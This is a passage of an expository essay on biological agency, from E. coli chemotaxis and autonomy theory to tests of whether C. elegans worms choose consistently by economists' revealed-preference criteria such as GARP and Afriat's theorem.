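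Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that bacteria compare concentrations over time rather than across space. They suddenly mixed swimming *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with more attractant. The new concentration was the same everywhere, so the cells had no spatial gradient to follow, but for a while they hardly tumbled. After a sudden drop in concentration, they tumbled far more than usual.

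The cell makes this comparison using a handful of proteins. Several thousand receptors sit in its membrane, mostly in clusters at the ends, and different types bind different chemicals, such as the amino acids aspartate and serine. An unbound receptor keeps the enzyme CheA active. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA slows down. Another enzyme removes the phosphate from the CheY that still carries it within a fraction of a second, so the cell runs for longer.

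The receptors also hold the memory. One enzyme keeps adding small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and another enzyme removes the tags faster when CheA is active. The more tags a receptor carries, the more strongly it switches CheA on. If *a* is the activity of CheA, *m* is the number of tags and *a*₀ is the activity at which adding and removing balance, then roughly

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*)

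where *k* is small, so the tags change slowly. A rise in attractant pushes *a* below *a*₀ almost at once. Tags then build up over several seconds until *a* returns to *a*₀, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again even though the concentration is still high. The receptors' binding reflects the concentration now, their tags reflect the concentration over the last few seconds, and the mismatch between the two controls the tumbling. Berg and other colleagues later measured the length of this memory by giving cells brief pulses of attractant. In effect, the cells compared the last second with the three seconds before it.

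Engineers call this arrangement integral feedback, and many industrial temperature controllers use it.

### What a thermostat lacks

A bacterium and a good thermostat can both have feedback and memory. The important difference is that the bacterium uses its food to power its motors and to build its flagella, receptors and enzymes. This is autonomy in the biologist's sense, which none of Okasha's four concepts captures.

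In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) propose three conditions for agency. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual (individuality), be the active source of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate those interactions by its own norms (normativity).

Gas in a container isn't an individual, because only the container keeps it together. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A thermostat's parts hold together physically, but what counts as part of it depends on the job people give it. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer to be an agent, and so on without end. A bacterium avoids this regress because it produces and repairs its own membrane. This at least partly answers Abel and colleagues,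 who hold that an agent's boundary is always part of a chosen frame.

Asymmetry is harder to define. We might say that an agent is whatever supplies the energy for an interaction, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. Nor do statistical measures of influence help much, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it interact with the air in almost the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker. Let *S* be the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. Each affects the other:

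d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Here *Q* is the set of conditions that shape the interaction. The agent sometimes alters some of these conditions, which the environment typically doesn't do, but this asymmetry isn't part of the two equations. The diver alters conditions by jumping, and the bacterium by changing how often its motors reverse.

An agent's actions must also serve its own norms. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremor, but the tremor isn't an action because it doesn't serve any norm of theirs. Serving a norm isn't enough either. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's needs, but the kitten isn't acting because its mother is regulating the warmth. For Barandiaran and colleagues, an organism has norms because it has to keep doing certain things in order to exist. It can fail to do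 them, as when a bacterium doesn't find food, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

Their full definition combines the three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on another and enables another, and the network adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Their clearest example is a living cell, though they allow that patterns of nerve activity or social habits might also form such a network.

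Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent when its chemotaxis (its movement up or down a chemical gradient) depends on its metabolism. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that mutant *E. coli* that couldn't use the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and that normal cells swam towards some similar chemicals that they couldn't use either. Much of the cell's steering therefore responds to particular molecules, whether or not they benefit the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest of the organism, acts as an external constraint on it. The pathway from receptors to motors looks rather like such a subsystem. *E. coli* also has receptors that respond to its own energy supply, and the movements they control fit the definition much better.

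### Closure of constraints

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, leading theorists of autonomy, give a more exact account of what it means for a system to maintain itself. Their account rests on a distinction between processes and constraints (Cuciniello 2026, *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*). A process transforms matter or energy, while a constraint shapes a process and stays the same for as long as the process takes. An amoeba's outer membrane, for example, constrains what enters and leaves the cell. Over a longer period, the membrane is also a process, since the amoeba continually rebuilds it.

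A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. Three of the many constraints in *E. coli* show the idea. Ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, constrain how amino acids join together. Some of these proteins are enzymes that constrain the reactions producing the membrane's fatty molecules. The membrane constrains diffusion, so raw materials stay concentrated enough for the cell to build more ribosomes. If any one of the three stopped working, the cell would eventually lose the other two.

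The flagella belong to the same closed set. Ribosomes build their proteins, and the flagella help bring in the food that everything else needs by constraining how the cell moves. This theory treats agency as the part of a closed organisation that manages its interactions with its environment. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes bacterial chemotaxis as the theory's standard example of agency.

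A thermostat also constrains a process, the flow of heat into a house, but nothing in the house produces the thermostat. A candle flame is more like an organism because it melts the wax it burns, but it has no distinct parts that produce one another.

Fulda objects that the theory ties goals too closely to survival. An animal can pursue a goal, such as lowering its body temperature slightly or catching a particular insect, and fail without dying. Defenders could reply that a type of behaviour need only help the organism to survive on the whole. Reproduction is harder for them to explain. Male antechinuses, small marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, which makes it hard to see their mating as self-maintenance.

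Fulda also objects that explaining how a behaviour helps maintain the organism leaves out what the organism would have done in different circumstances. If the glucose had been elsewhere, the bacterium would have made a different series of runs and tumbles and probably still reached it. A rival account, associated with Denis Walsh, defines agency by this pattern of behaviour and not by what is inside the organism. It explains what an organism does by its goals, the range of responses open to it and what its surroundings offer. This account captures the flexibility well but gives no strict rule for which physical systems are agents. Fulda proposes using the behaviour to identify agents and closure to explain how they are physically possible.

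### Burge's primitive agency

The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed a different test in 2009. He argued that agency is older than perception or belief, and that its primitive form is functional, coordinated behaviour by a whole individual. On this view eating can be an action, but digestion can't, because only part of the animal does it. Burge counts at least some single-celled organisms as agents, including the paramecium, which swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs in coordination.

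The two approaches disagree about whether some of a cell's activities count as agency. A cell that pumps ions out through its membrane is regulating its exchanges with its surroundings to keep itself going, which is enough for agency in autonomy theory. Burge wouldn't count the pumping as an action, because it isn't behaviour by the whole cell.

*E. coli* is a harder case for Burge's test than the paramecium. Its runs move the whole cell, usually benefit it, and happen only when the flagella work together, whereas a tumble can begin when a single motor reverses. A run is therefore more plausibly the bacterium's action than a tumble is, although the cell finds its food only by alternating between them.

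### Does agency explain anything?

According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued in 2022 that the concept of agency helps fill gaps in gene-centred explanations of how organisms get their traits, how offspring inherit them and where new traits come from. They define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets.

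Genetically identical plants can grow broad, thin leaves in shade and small, thick ones in sun. Genes alone don't determine which leaf develops, and Sultan, Moczek and Walsh argue that the explanation must also include how the plant as a whole adjusts its development to its conditions. Organisms can also influence their own evolution. Quanta Magazine points out that when animals start eating a new plant, they change which traits natural selection will favour in their descendants, even though no gene specifies that they should try it.

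DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reply in *Biological agency* that this is "a concept without a research program". They argue that goal-directedness comes in two forms. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other depends on mental representations of goals, which perhaps only a few animals with complex nervous systems have. They see no further feature shared by yeast, ferns and mammals that only agency could explain.

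They also doubt that we can identify an organism's goals from what it reliably does. Animals reliably die, and gravity keeps them near the ground, but neither is a goal. We could count only beneficial outcomes as goals, but it is hard to judge what is beneficial. A human observer would probably call the antechinus's mating self-destructive, for example. To find out whether it is adaptive, biologists have to check whether males that mate this way leave more offspring, which means appealing to natural selection again.

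DiFrisco and Gawne also dispute the claim that the whole organism controls its parts. To test a claim about causes, an experimenter changes one thing and looks for an effect on another. But nobody can change a whole yeast cell while leaving its parts alone, so no experiment can separate the influence of the whole from that of the parts. In the case of the plant and its leaves, they would include light in the description of the mechanism, just as biologists already include signals from neighbouring cells when they explain what a stem cell turns into.

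*E. coli* is one of DiFrisco and Gawne's main examples. When lactose is present and glucose is scarce, the cell switches on the *lac* operon, a group of genes that let it digest lactose. Some biologists call this a decision. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to say that the cell moves between two stable states, because researchers can model and test that. Some non-living systems that nobody would call agents, such as fluids heated from below, also switch between stable patterns.

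In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies to this criticism that agency is a phenomenon to explain, not a rival to mechanism or natural selection. Photosynthesis and the melting of ice both consist of molecular events, but scientists still find it useful to talk about photosynthesis and melting. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) published a survey with a similar argument: atoms have no emotions, yet hardly anyone concludes that emotions are unreal. Ball adds that natural selection explains why foxes chase hares but explains almost nothing about how a particular chase will go. For that, we need to know how the fox weighs its hunger against the danger and the distance.

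Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, can't swim. They drift until they bump into a host. Yet Ball says that a phage pursues a bacterium through feedback between sensing and movement, much as a fox pursues a hare. His example supports DiFrisco and Gawne's view that the language of agency encourages this kind of mistake.

Sultan replied in Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood the proposal. She says there is nothing "supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" about it. In her view, agency results from natural processes, involves no conscious desire or intention, and can be tested empirically.

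These replies deal well with the suspicion that agency is a mysterious force, but they are less convincing on whether the concept leads to new research. Biologists worked out how *E. coli* swims towards food, down to the individual proteins, without needing a concept of agency. Okasha remarks in the same article that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist who thinks all living things are agents, agrees that the concept still needs a proper theory. His colleague Henry Potter suggests starting with ways to measure different dimensions of agency.

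### White blood cells, hearts and tissues

Even if organisms are agents, they may not be the only ones in nature. Neutrophils, a common type of white blood cell, crawl after bacteria by following chemical trails, and a film of one chasing a bacterium among red blood cells looks much like a hunt. Like *E. coli*, a neutrophil has its own membrane and enzymes. But as Fulda notes, it engulfs bacteria to protect the body rather than to feed itself.

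That makes the chase a difficult case for autonomy theory, which requires an agent's behaviour to help maintain the agent. The chase mostly doesn't help maintain the neutrophil. It does help maintain the whole body, but if the body is the agent, the neutrophil is only one of its tools. Some autonomy theorists nevertheless list the chase among their examples of agency. Denying that the neutrophil acts would reserve agency for whole organisms, but the same reasoning would imply that a honeybee isn't acting when it stings an intruder and dies.

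Hearts are easier to exclude, even though they count as minimal agents. Cuciniello notes that a heart works only if the lungs take in oxygen and the vessels carry it around the body, and both depend on the heart. The heart is therefore only one constraint in a closed set. The same is true of most tissues.

The biologist Michael Levin thinks it is a mistake to reserve agency for any one level. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) define an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals. Cells, tissues, ant colonies, companies, robots and even home thermostats can qualify, but a piece of granite can't. They think agency comes in degrees, and that a system must at least keep working towards a goal despite difficulties and be able to reach it from different starting points. They treat how much agency to ascribe to a system as a practical question. If training or signalling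 to a group of cells gives us more control than rewiring its genes, they argue, we should treat the group as an agent to that extent.

Much of their evidence comes from growth and repair. Flatworms' heads degenerate in a barium solution, but the worms then change the activity of a handful of genes and grow new heads that tolerate barium. Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have much larger cells but still build a body of the right size and shape. Several cells normally join to form the wall of a kidney tubule, but one very large cell can bend round to form the tube by itself. This is good evidence that tissues can reach the same end by different means.

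Levin and Resnik also treat the small effort some interventions take as evidence of goals. In one experiment, a treatment during the first 24 hours led an animal to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. This evidence is weaker, because a small trigger can also start a long process that has no goal, as when a match starts a forest fire.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a way to distinguish between levels. They imagine moving something to a random place in its normal biological environment. If it could sustain itself and reproduce there for a time, it is a candidate for having goals. If it could do so only after someone put it back in a particular position in a larger system, any goals more plausibly belong to that system.

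| Entity | Candidate for having goals? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gene | No | By itself it generally lacks the site where copying starts |
| Chromosome | Only within the nucleus | It has such sites, but needs the nucleus's copying machinery |
| Cell | Usually | Free-living cells do well, and many body cells survive a move |
| Tissue | Rarely | A skin graft dies without a blood supply |
| Organ | Rarely | It needs reconnecting to vessels and nerves |
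| Organism | Usually | It can live and reproduce without a fixed position |
| Social insect colony | Often | Beekeepers routinely move whole hives |

There are exceptions within the levels. Long motor neurons soon die outside their place in the body. Some retrotransposons, which are stretches of DNA that can be copied into new parts of the genome, carry the instructions for their own copying, so they pass even though ordinary genes fail. Other retrotransposons pass only if the first kind are present to supply the necessary proteins.

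The result always depends on the environment chosen, and Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice is partly arbitrary. To the objection that lab-grown meat survives outside an animal, they reply that it wouldn't survive in a random spot in the laboratory. That is fair, but the test also gives odd results for some organisms. A newborn kitten would soon die away from its mother, and a mule can't reproduce anywhere. A mature neutrophil can live for a while almost anywhere in the body but can't divide, so it passes only half the test.

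Bourrat and Barron don't claim that everything that passes the test really has goals, and they allow biologists to speak of purposes in things that fail it, as when a textbook says that the heart is for pumping blood. Their results support part of the thesis that organisms are agents, since they distinguish organisms from tissues and organs. But they don't distinguish organisms from cells or colonies, so they give no reason to think that organisms alone are agents.

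### The bacterium under the other three concepts

*E. coli* senses and responds, so it is an intelligent agent, and it keeps an internal record of the recent past. But it does no better than the thermostat on Kenton and colleagues' causal test. If a mutation caused attractants to make the cell tumble more instead of less, it would drift away from food for the rest of its life, and only natural selection over generations could correct the mistake.

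Whether a bacterium is a rational agent depends on its choices over many trials, since any single run is partly random. An economist could put two attractants on opposite sides of a chamber and record where most of the cells go. Such experiments show that the preference depends on how many receptors of each type the cells have, and these numbers change as a population becomes denser. A utility function could still describe the cells, but it would have to depend on their current state.

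The bacterium is not an intentional agent on a realist view. Its methyl tags carry information about recent concentrations, but as Barandiaran and colleagues observe, it cannot detect its own movement through space, only a signal that rises and falls. The mutants that couldn't use galactose still swam towards it, which shows that the bacterium doesn't act on the value of what it will find. Dennett could still treat it as wanting food and would usually predict its behaviour correctly. But it would not meet Jonathan Bennett's stricter condition, because nearly all the chemicals that attract it work through the same protein, CheY, so one mechanism explains its response to them.

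## A worm choosing between foods: agency as consistent choice

A thermostat has too few options to contradict itself, and a bacterium's preferences change with the receptors it is carrying. To test the economist's concept of agency better, we need an animal that faces many choices, some of which could conflict. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) applies a test from the study of human shoppers to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with only 302 neurons. The worm lives in rotting fruit and stems and eats bacteria.

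### What a purchase reveals

Nobody can observe utility, so economists infer it from what people buy. Suppose a shopper has 8 dollars to spend on oranges at 2 dollars each and apples at 1 dollar each. She could buy 4 oranges, 8 apples, or a mixture such as 3 oranges and 2 apples. On a graph with oranges on one axis and apples on the other, the bundles that cost 8 dollars lie on a straight line called the budget line. Its slope reflects the prices, since she must give up two apples for each extra orange.

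If she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the one she bought at least as much, since she may have been indifferent and picked at random. If the other bundle would have left her with change, and she always prefers more fruit to less, she must like her own bundle strictly more. Otherwise she would have bought the other bundle and spent the change on extra fruit.

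The argument here depends heavily on the assumption that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without some such assumption any set of purchases fits a utility function that gives every bundle the same number, because someone who doesn't care what she gets can buy anything without contradicting herself.

Now suppose that the shopper buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. A week later the two prices have swapped, and she buys 2 oranges and 3 apples. Here is what each bundle costs:

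| Bundle | First week (oranges 2, apples 1) | Second week (oranges 1, apples 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 oranges, 2 apples | 8 dollars (bought) | 7 dollars |
| 2 oranges, 3 apples | 7 dollars | 8 dollars (bought) |

Each time, she could have had the other bundle with a dollar to spare. In the first week that dollar would have bought a fourth apple. Writing oranges first, her utility function would have to satisfy

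*u*(3, 2) ≥ *u*(2, 4) > *u*(2, 3)

In the second week the spare dollar would have bought a fourth orange, so

*u*(2, 3) ≥ *u*(4, 2) > *u*(3, 2)

No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can fit her purchases, because it would have to assign each of the two bundles a higher number than the other.

Contradictions can also run through a longer chain, as when someone's purchases reveal a preference for *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids them all. Let *x*₁ be the bundle bought at prices *p*₁, *x*₂ the bundle bought at prices *p*₂, and so on, and let *p*₁·*x*₂ be what the second bundle would have cost at the first prices. Then *x*₁ R *x*₂ ("is revealed preferred to") means that *p*₁·*x*₂ ≤ *p*₁·*x*₁, and *x*₁ P *x*₂ ("is strictly revealed preferred to") means that *p*₁·*x*₂ < *p*₁·*x*₁. GARP says that there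 must be no chain of purchases in which

*x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ and *x*ₖ P *x*₁

This extends transitivity to choices where the amounts matter. Katzen and colleagues note that most studies of transitivity in animals offer pairs of separate items, such as two mates or two foods. Those experiments can detect a cycle in an animal's preferences, but not whether it takes less when more is available.

### Afriat's theorem

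Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function must obey GARP. Along a chain of choices that GARP forbids, utility would never rise from one bundle to the next, yet the last bundle would need to have higher utility than the first, which is impossible.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the less obvious converse, that if a finite set of purchases obeys GARP, some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function fits all of them. Concave means that further units of a good never add more utility than earlier units did. So economists can't use such purchases to test whether a consumer's utility is concave, because any purchases that fit an increasing utility function also fit a concave one.

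The proof shows how to build the function. For each purchase *t*, find a utility number *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, which acts as the value of a dollar on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ)

If the purchases satisfy GARP, these numbers exist, and a computer can find them quickly. The utility of any bundle *x* is then the smallest value of *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ) across all the purchases.

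Suppose the shopper had instead bought 2 oranges and 4 apples in the first week, and 4 oranges and 2 apples in the second. Each bundle cost 8 dollars when she bought it and would have cost 10 in the other week, so there is no contradiction. Setting both utility numbers to 8 and both values of λ to 1 gives

*U* = the smaller of (2 × oranges + apples) and (oranges + 2 × apples)

In the first week, 2 × oranges + apples is what she spends, so no bundle she can afford scores above 8, and hers scores exactly 8. The same goes for the second week.

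Multiplying the number of oranges by the number of apples gives another function that fits just as well. She might also be following a rule that has nothing to do with utility, such as spending half her money on each fruit, which she did in both weeks. Afriat's theorem guarantees that an as-if description exists, but it doesn't identify the shopper's reasons.

The theorem concerns choices whose outcomes are certain, and choices between gambles require further axioms. Economists run the test on laboratory choices and on scanner records of what people buy, as in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025). They can also measure how badly someone fails, using Afriat's efficiency index, which is the largest fraction of each budget that an analyst can count without finding a contradiction. For the inconsistent shopper it is 7/8, because her contradiction disappears once we ignore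 one dollar in eight. According to Katzen and colleagues, other researchers have used the index to measure inconsistency in patients with frontal lobe damage and to relate children's consistency to their mathematical ability.

### Prices for a worm

To give the worm this test, Katzen and colleagues needed two goods, prices and a budget. The goods were two species of bacteria, labeled H (high quality) and M (medium quality) because worms grow faster on H. Worms raised on one species pumped more slowly when they first encountered the other, which showed that they could tell the two apart.

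A worm swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, and each contraction is called a pump. Each pump takes in roughly the same volume of liquid, so a worm gets twice as many bacteria per pump when the density of bacteria in the liquid doubles. The researchers treated pumps as money, so the price of a food, in pumps per bacterium, is one divided by its density of bacteria.

They then built a small chip in which a stream of H flowed alongside a stream of M. A vacuum clamp held a single worm by the middle at the boundary, so its head could move between the streams, while electrodes recorded every pump. Each pump the worm made in one stream was one it could not make in the other, so the chip imposed the trade-off physically, without the worm needing to know that it had a budget.

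Some worms pump faster than others, so the researchers used the share of pumps each worm made in each stream. If *f* is the share made in H, and *d*H and *d*M are the densities, the worm eats *f* × *d*H of H and (1 − *f*) × *d*M of M. Suppose H has a density of 1 and M a density of 3. A worm that pumps only in H gets 1 unit of H, one that pumps only in M gets 3 units of M, and one that splits its pumps equally gets 0.5 units of H and 1.5 of M. All three results lie on the same budget line, and changing the densities produces a new line.

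The experiment used seven pairs of densities. One group of worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, and the other on a plate of ordinary laboratory bacteria. Between 6 and 28 worms from each group faced each pair of densities, for 12 minutes each. When the foods were equally dense, both groups made most of their pumps in H, and the worms with experience of both foods favoured H more strongly. Both groups made most of their pumps in M when H was dilute enough. Each group's average choices obeyed GARP across all seven budget lines.

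A formula that economists often use for human consumers also fitted the averages well:

*U* = (β*q*H^ρ + (1 − β)*q*M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *q*H and *q*M are the amounts eaten, β is the weight given to H, and ρ reflects how easily one food replaces the other. If ρ is 1, the foods are perfect substitutes, like blue and black pens, and the chooser should spend everything on whichever is better value. The worms almost always ate a mixture, so their ρ was below 1. Experience with both foods raised β and ρ.

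### How hard was the test?

Each worm faced only one budget line. Testing for consistency requires at least two choices, so the experiment could not show whether any individual worm was inconsistent. Seven averages, each from different worms, together satisfied GARP. Katzen and colleagues had a good reason for this design, since a worm that keeps feeding becomes full and its preferences may change. But the utility function therefore describes a typical worm rather than any individual worm in the experiment.

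The seven lines also made the test very easy to pass. The researchers simulated worms that chose a random share of pumps on each line, and 87 per cent of the simulated data sets passed. A perfectly consistent chooser is only about 1.15 times as likely to pass as a random one (1 ÷ 0.87), so passing is very weak evidence of consistency. The researchers also redrew the averages 100 million times, within the uncertainty of the measurements, and never found a violation. This makes it unlikely that sampling error hid a violation, but random choosers would still usually pass the test.

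Katzen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond by predicting how worms would do on a test often given to people. The test uses eleven budget lines, on which random choices obey GARP only 6 per cent of the time. To make the prediction, the researchers fitted a curve to the worms' choices that gives the share of pumps in H for any ratio of the two densities. Even with random variation added, the predicted choices obeyed GARP at least 98 per cent of the time.

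This is a forecast, as no worm has been tested on the eleven lines. The predicted choices are so consistent because the share of pumps in H never falls as H becomes denser relative to M, and Katzen and colleagues prove that any chooser with this property obeys GARP. Suppose two budget lines cross, and H is denser relative to M on line B than on line A. Since the lines cross, H must also be denser on B in absolute terms. For a contradiction, the choice on each line would have to lie below the other line, which could only happen if the worm ate less H on B than on A. But the worm eats more H on B, because at least as large a share of its pumps is in H and each of those pumps brings in more food. With only two goods, any longer chain of contradictions includes a direct one, so ruling out direct contradictions is enough.

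The proof also shows that a worm could pass GARP without sensing its food. A worm that couldn't taste or smell anything, and swung its head evenly from side to side, would make half its pumps in each stream whatever the streams contained. Its curve would be flat, which the proof allows. Like the shopper who spends half her money on each fruit, it would behave as if it maximised the product of the two amounts, and it would pass with any number of budget lines. So although GARP can rule out erratic choice, passing it doesn't show that a chooser takes any account of its options. The best evidence that real worms weigh one food against the other is that their choices changed with the densities, which Katzen and colleagues measured directly.

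The forecast also assumes that only the ratio of the densities matters, although the experiment tried just one pair of densities at each ratio. A later study from the same laboratory, *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (Millet, Faumont and colleagues, 2025), gives this assumption some support. The researchers used an antibiotic to make bacteria grow into long filaments, which were as nutritious as normal bacteria but harder to eat. In a T-shaped maze, worms preferred normal bacteria when both kinds were equally dense, and filaments when these were twice as dense. When the filaments were 1.5 times as dense, the worms had no detectable preference, so the extra effort seemed to reduce the food's value by a third. If this reduction is the same at all densities, worms should also have no preference between normal bacteria at a density of 2 and filaments at 3, or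 between normal bacteria at 0.5 and filaments at 0.75. The researchers found no preference in either case.

The worms probably did something simpler than comparing both options before choosing, as a person might when discounting a reward for the effort involved. They entered patches of filaments and patches of normal bacteria at the same rate but left the filaments sooner, which could produce the preference without any comparison between the two ends of the maze.

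### A cycle among three odours

The worms in Katzen and colleagues' chip always chose between the same two foods. When other researchers varied which options appeared together, they found the same species could be thoroughly inconsistent.

Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with two attractive smells or tastes towards the edges, and counted how many went to each. They used seven substances at various strengths, plus a neutral option, making 28 options and 378 pairs. In over 85 per cent of pairs, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more when offered alone, as we would expect if each option had a fixed value.

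The worms' preferences among three odours did not fit this pattern. At certain concentrations, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The cycle persisted when the experimenters repeated the comparisons on 14 days. As with the bird at the feeder, no utility function can fit such a cycle.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if no member's do. Suppose a third of the worms rank the odours, from best to worst, trimethylthiazole, isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl; another third rank them isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl, trimethylthiazole; and the rest rank them diacetyl, trimethylthiazole, isoamyl alcohol. Every worm is transitive, but two-thirds of them prefer trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, two-thirds prefer isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and two-thirds prefer diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. This is Condorcet's voting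 paradox, which can also affect committees and electorates.

If fixed individual tastes like these caused the cycle, the minority of worms that chose trimethylthiazole over diacetyl should choose it again. Iwanir and colleagues retested those worms and found that they significantly preferred diacetyl. Pooling worms with different fixed rankings therefore doesn't explain the result. The retest didn't follow one worm through all three comparisons, but it did test for this pooling effect, which Katzen and colleagues' averages don't rule out.

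The cause lies largely in a pair of sensory neurons called AWA, which respond to both trimethylthiazole and diacetyl. When the experimenters filled the dish with a moderate background of diacetyl, worms stopped approaching trimethylthiazole and moved away from it. A background of trimethylthiazole, however, did not reduce their attraction to diacetyl. Diacetyl acts on AWA through a receptor called ODR-10, and mutants without that receptor still approached trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was present. Trimethylthiazole and isoamyl alcohol interact in a similar but milder way. The worm's attraction to trimethylthiazole therefore depends on what else it can smell.

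The interference also disrupted choices among three options. With plain buffer as the third option, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as chose diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the buffer, about twice as many chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol, and only about a tenth chose trimethylthiazole. This reversal violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the relative preference between two others. It also violates regularity, which requires that adding an option not make an existing one more popular. People do something similar when a shop adds an unattractive product to make another one look better.

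Full cycles were rare. Iwanir and colleagues could confidently classify 243 combinations of three different substances, and only 3 per cent were fully intransitive. An economist could still describe the worm's choices with a utility function by treating "trimethylthiazole near diacetyl" and "trimethylthiazole near isoamyl alcohol" as different options. But if any change in the surroundings creates a new option, no set of choices can be inconsistent, and calling the worm a rational agent rules nothing out. A more informative description is that typical worms choose consistently between H and M, as far as anyone has tested, and inconsistently among these three odours.

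### Can anyone exploit a cycle?

The best-known argument that a rational agent must have transitive preferences is the money pump. Suppose a person prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples, and she is holding a pear. A trader offers her an apple for the pear and one cent, and she accepts. The trader then offers an orange for the apple and a cent, and finally the original pear for the orange and a cent. She accepts these trades too, because each gives her a fruit she prefers to the one she has. She ends up with the same pear and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the trades until she has no money left.

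Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, reviews several weaknesses in this argument. The argument assumes that her preferences stay the same throughout, which rationality doesn't seem to require. It also relies on the judgement that being exploited is bad, so it is about how people should choose, not how they do. We might add that she could notice what the trader was doing and refuse the next offer. It would also be hard to exploit Iwanir and colleagues' worms this way. Their cycle appeared when they met two odours at a time, but when all three were present at similar concentrations, more than half went to diacetyl.

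Veit thinks there is a stronger reply from biology. In 2007 the biologist Alasdair Houston and colleagues modelled an animal that has to avoid starving over the winter. It can forage in three ways, which offer the same amount of food but differ in the chance of finding it and the risk of meeting a predator. The best way depends on how much energy the animal has stored. At some intermediate levels of reserves, the strategy that maximises its fitness involves intransitive choices, which together form the best available policy even though each might look irrational in isolation. Veit gives an everyday comparison: nobody would call a conference guest irrational for taking steak from a buffet, then going back for salad and again for peaches, instead of choosing steak three times.

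A defender of transitivity can answer that salad after steak is a different option from salad on an empty stomach. That is reasonable in this case because we know how eating changes hunger, but redescribing the options in this way could make any choices count as consistent.

The philosopher Donald Davidson also defended transitivity by comparing preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, we could not make sense of measuring length, and he thought "preferred to" was similar. The economist Paul Anand replied that preference might be more like the results of matches between sports teams. A low-ranked team may have the right players to beat the champions, and nobody finds this paradoxical. The worm's three odours fit Anand's comparison better than Davidson's. The worm chooses diacetyl over trimethylthiazole because of how those two odours interact in a pair of neurons, not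 because diacetyl ranks higher on a scale.

### What is the chooser after?

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen made a more basic objection, that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. Suppose a guest is offered a small and a medium slice of cake and takes the small one. When the plate also holds a large slice, he takes the medium one. Adding the large slice has reversed his choice between the other two, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, just as the worms' choices did. But he wants as much cake as he can get without taking the biggest slice, and both choices serve that aim.

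We don't know of any aim that the worms' reversal serves, and data on their choices can't show whether there is one. Bacteria release some of these odours, so a worm might conceivably learn something from a mixture about which species are nearby. But the concentrations in the dish may not be typical of rotting fruit, and the reversal may be a side effect of using the same neurons to detect different things.

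Sen's point also applies to choosers who pass the test. Katzen and colleagues ask what their worms were maximising, and find it easier to rule out answers than to give one. A worm maximising its intake of H would have pumped only in the H stream, and one maximising its total food intake would have pumped only in the denser stream. Growth doesn't explain the choices either. Worms grow at about 0.50 per day on H and 0.43 on M, a difference so small that a worm maximising its growth would also have chosen the denser stream, except when the densities were equal.

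Instead, the worms kept eating some of each. They might benefit from a mixed diet, or they might be checking whether something better has turned up on the other side. They may also be unable to reverse the swing of their heads quickly enough to stay in one stream. Their apparent taste for variety would then be partly a mechanical limitation, although the same utility function would still fit their choices.

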